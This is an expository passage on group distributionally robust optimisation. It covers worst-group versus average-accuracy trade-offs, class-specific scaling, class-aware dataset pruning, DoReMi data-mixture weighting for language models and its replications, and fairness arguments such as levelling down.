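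The prior also matters because it allows nearly ten times as much loss when the exponent is 1 as when it is 2.5, and about 500 times as much when it is 0. The exponents for English words and for the common objects that infants see are about 1 or lower, although Majumdar presents 2.5 as typical of the real world. A learner with this prior would therefore have weaker guarantees in some realistic cases than it has at 2.5.

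### Measured trade-offs

Much of the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy can be adjusted without retraining. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) multiply a trained model's score for each class by its own constant before choosing the highest. If a portrait scores 0.7 for dark hair and 0.3 for blond, tripling the blond score changes the answer to blond. Trying many constants produces a curve of worst-group against average accuracy for one model. The best point on the curve can then be chosen using a validation set with group labels.

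Seo and Han also tried a version that sorts images into 20 clusters by their features and sets separate constants for each cluster. The table shows both accuracies when they chose the constants for the worst group.

| | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.5% | 95.5% | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| With class scaling | 82.1% | 92.2% | 81.6% | 97.2% |
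| With scaling by cluster | 87.2% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% |

On CelebA, class scaling raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points and lowered average accuracy by 3. Blond men belong to the less common class, so shifting predictions towards "blond" helps them. On Waterbirds, the two rare groups belong to opposite classes, so a shift that helps waterbirds on land hurts landbirds over water. This probably explains why class scaling helped less on Waterbirds, and why separate constants for each cluster helped so much more.

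Seo and Han's main results make scaling look more effective because they choose the constants separately to maximise each accuracy. When scaled for average accuracy, the ordinary CelebA model reaches 95.8% on average but only 45.0% on its worst group. With one set of constants for both scores, group DRO still beats either kind of scaling on CelebA. Training with group labels therefore improved the trade-off itself, though by much less than a comparison with the unscaled model suggests. Seo and Han suspect that many training methods mainly adjust predictions as scaling does, without learning better features.

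Other trade-offs do not show up in average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher adjusted (equal-weight) accuracy but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

A hypothetical screening test shows how this happens. Among 1,000 patients, 10 are ill. One model finds 5 of them and raises 5 false alarms, so its accuracy on ill patients and its precision are both 50%. Another finds 9 and raises 91 false alarms. Its accuracy is at least 90% on both ill and healthy patients, but only 9% of its alarms are correct. Yang and colleagues find this most alarming in medical diagnosis. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, group DRO with classes as its groups raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%, but worst-group accuracy does not measure what share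 of alarms are false.

Choosing between trained models by their average accuracy can also reduce accuracy on rare groups. In six of the datasets, the model with the best overall validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced this gap to 1.8 points.

Protecting the worst class sometimes means favoring hard classes over rare ones. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) study how to shrink a dataset. Existing methods remove examples that seem uninformative, and one of the best by average accuracy removed entire classes when it cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size. Their method keeps a share of each class proportional to the model's error rate on that class, and chooses the examples within it at random. A class with 60% error keeps six times the share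 of a class with 10% error, unless one of them runs out of examples.

Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Most of that drop came from having less data, since removing examples at random from the whole dataset lowered the average almost as much. CIFAR-100's classes were originally the same size, so the method improved the worst class by making class sizes unequal.

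Vysogorets and colleagues explain this with two classes whose single feature follows a bell curve. One class is centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at +1 with a standard deviation of 1. With equal amounts of data, the boundary with the lowest average error gives error rates of 4.8% for the narrower class and 12.1% for the wider one. The boundary that minimises the worse class's error gives 9.1% for both, which raises the average error by about 0.65 percentage points. Ordinary training finds that boundary if the wider class supplies two thirds of the data, because the ideal ratio of class sizes equals the ratio of standard deviations. Equal class sizes therefore do not always minimise the worst class's error.

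### Data mixtures for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make it. They worked with the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, or domains, in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using each domain's excess loss, which is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the reference model's. Record the average weight of each domain over the run.
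3. Use those weights as the sampling shares for a model about 30 times larger.

Subtracting the reference loss keeps inherently unpredictable text from dominating training, as in Oren and colleagues' work on topics. In all 22 domains, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better than one trained on the default mix. Log-perplexity (average loss per token) fell from 1.71 to 1.46 in the worst domain and from 1.64 to 1.40 on average. The model also reached the default model's accuracy on question answering and similar tasks in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

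Thirteen of the domains improved even though their share of the data fell. The share of PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, and that very unpredictable text is already close to what an untrained model predicts. Both could then shrink with little harm, while the model learns skills that help in every domain from the extra text of medium difficulty. A gain in every domain does not contradict the two-group example, because a trade-off applies only when no change to the mix can help every group. The Pile's makers set the default shares by judgement, so the default mix may have been a poor one.

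Group DRO gave ten times as much weight to philosophy papers, one of the smallest domains, but it also raised the share of one set of web pages from 11% to 61%, so it did not flatten the distribution. Fewer domains improved when the model used to find the weights was the same size as the model trained with them. When both had 1 billion parameters, the model trained with the weights did better than the default model in 19 of 22 domains, while the model that Xie and colleagues trained directly with group DRO to find the weights did worse than the default in all 22.

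Later tests gave mixed results. *Aioli*, a 2024 study of mixing methods, reports that each existing method it tried did worse on at least one dataset than stratified sampling, which fixes every source's share in advance. The gap was as large as 6.9 points of perplexity. *DataFlex* (2026) reran DoReMi with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens, and the trade-off reappeared. The table shows log-perplexity for five of the seven sources.

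| Source | Natural share | Natural mix | DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 54.1% | 4.28 | 4.11 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 28.7% | 4.53 | 4.36 |
| GitHub | 4.2% | 2.64 | 3.42 |
| Wikipedia | 3.1% | 3.55 | 4.00 |
| StackExchange | 2.8% | 3.40 | 3.79 |

The overall loss fell, but three small sources did worse. With 30 billion tokens, DoReMi beat the natural mix on six of the seven sources and was negligibly worse on Common Crawl. *DataFlex* also reports gains on MMLU, but every score was between 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions.

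The amount of text available may explain some of these differences. *TANDEM* (2026) finds that mixing methods perform comparably when data are plentiful and differ more when data are scarce. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that small mixture experiments fail to scale because of differences in repetition. Suppose a source has 1 billion tokens and a 5% share of the mix. A trial run of 10 billion tokens uses half of the source, but a full run of 1 trillion goes through it 50 times. A share that looks ideal for a rare source in the trial could be far too high in the full run.

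Researchers have kept the worst-group objective while changing what counts as a group. *GRAPE* (2025) treats target tasks as the groups, raises the weight of those improving most slowly, and reports gains in reasoning and multilingual modelling. Outliers still tend to dominate the worst case, and *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has to correct for them.

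### Which objective to choose

If a developer knows how often each kind of case will come up, and every error matters equally, minimising the average error over that mix gives the fewest errors. But the training data may have a different mix, as in the X-ray dataset where most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain.

Errors can also differ in seriousness. In the two-group example, if an error on a rare case is k times as serious as one on a common case, the best prediction is

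$$c=\frac{k}{99+k}$$

With k = 10 this is about 0.09, and it reaches the worst-group answer of 0.5 only at k = 99. Worst-group training therefore assumes that errors on a very rare group are far more serious than other errors. A factor of 99 may well be right for a missed cancer compared with a false alarm, but it is probably too high for a misidentified bird.

Uncertainty about the future mix of groups is another reason to protect the worst group, because worst-group risk is the highest average risk over all possible mixes. But a developer who is sure that the rare group will stay below 5% of cases does not need to guard against a mix made up entirely of that group.

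Fairness arguments concern who bears the errors, not just how many there are. Holland and Hamada associate the worst-group objective with the philosopher John Rawls, and equal weight for every group with John Harsanyi's impartial observer. The second link holds only if the observer is equally likely to belong to any group. Harsanyi's observer instead imagines an equal chance of being any person, which weights groups by their size and gives the ordinary average. Giving every group equal weight means counting a language with a thousand speakers as much as one with a billion, which needs a separate justification.

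Some fairness criteria go further and require equal performance across groups. A model can meet them by doing better on the worse-off group or by doing worse on the better-off group, which philosophers call levelling down. For example, if a scanner misses 10% of tumours in one group and 30% in another, raising the first group's rate to 30% would make the two equal but would harm the first group without helping the second. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has more or less defaulted to strict egalitarianism, which judges justice by equality alone, and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

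Egalitarians reply that equality can be one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect but still worse overall. The philosopher Campbell Brown argues that critics who deny that it is better in any respect must explain what "better in a respect" means. Levelling down can also help some people. If a model ranks applicants from two groups for the same jobs and recognises talent well in only one group, making it equally poor for both removes the other group's disadvantage. This reply doesn't extend to detecting tumours, because patients, unlike job applicants, don't gain from one another's losses.

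The objection applies only in part to Group DRO, because its objective does not reward equality between groups. A model with 30% error in both groups scores the same as one with 10% error in one group and 30% in the other, since the objective ignores every group except the worst. A developer can favor the second model by using average loss to break ties.

A harder problem is that group DRO gives up any amount of accuracy on the common group for the smallest gain on the rare one. It would select a model that misses 29% of tumours in both groups over one that misses 10% in the common group and 30% in the rare group, even if the rare group is 1% of patients. One remedy is to cap the average loss and minimise the worst group's loss within that cap. In the two-group example, a cap of 0.018 leads to a prediction of 0.1 and lowers the rare group's loss only from 0.98 to 0.81. A cap that low protects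 the common group almost completely, and someone still has to decide whether it is the right cap.
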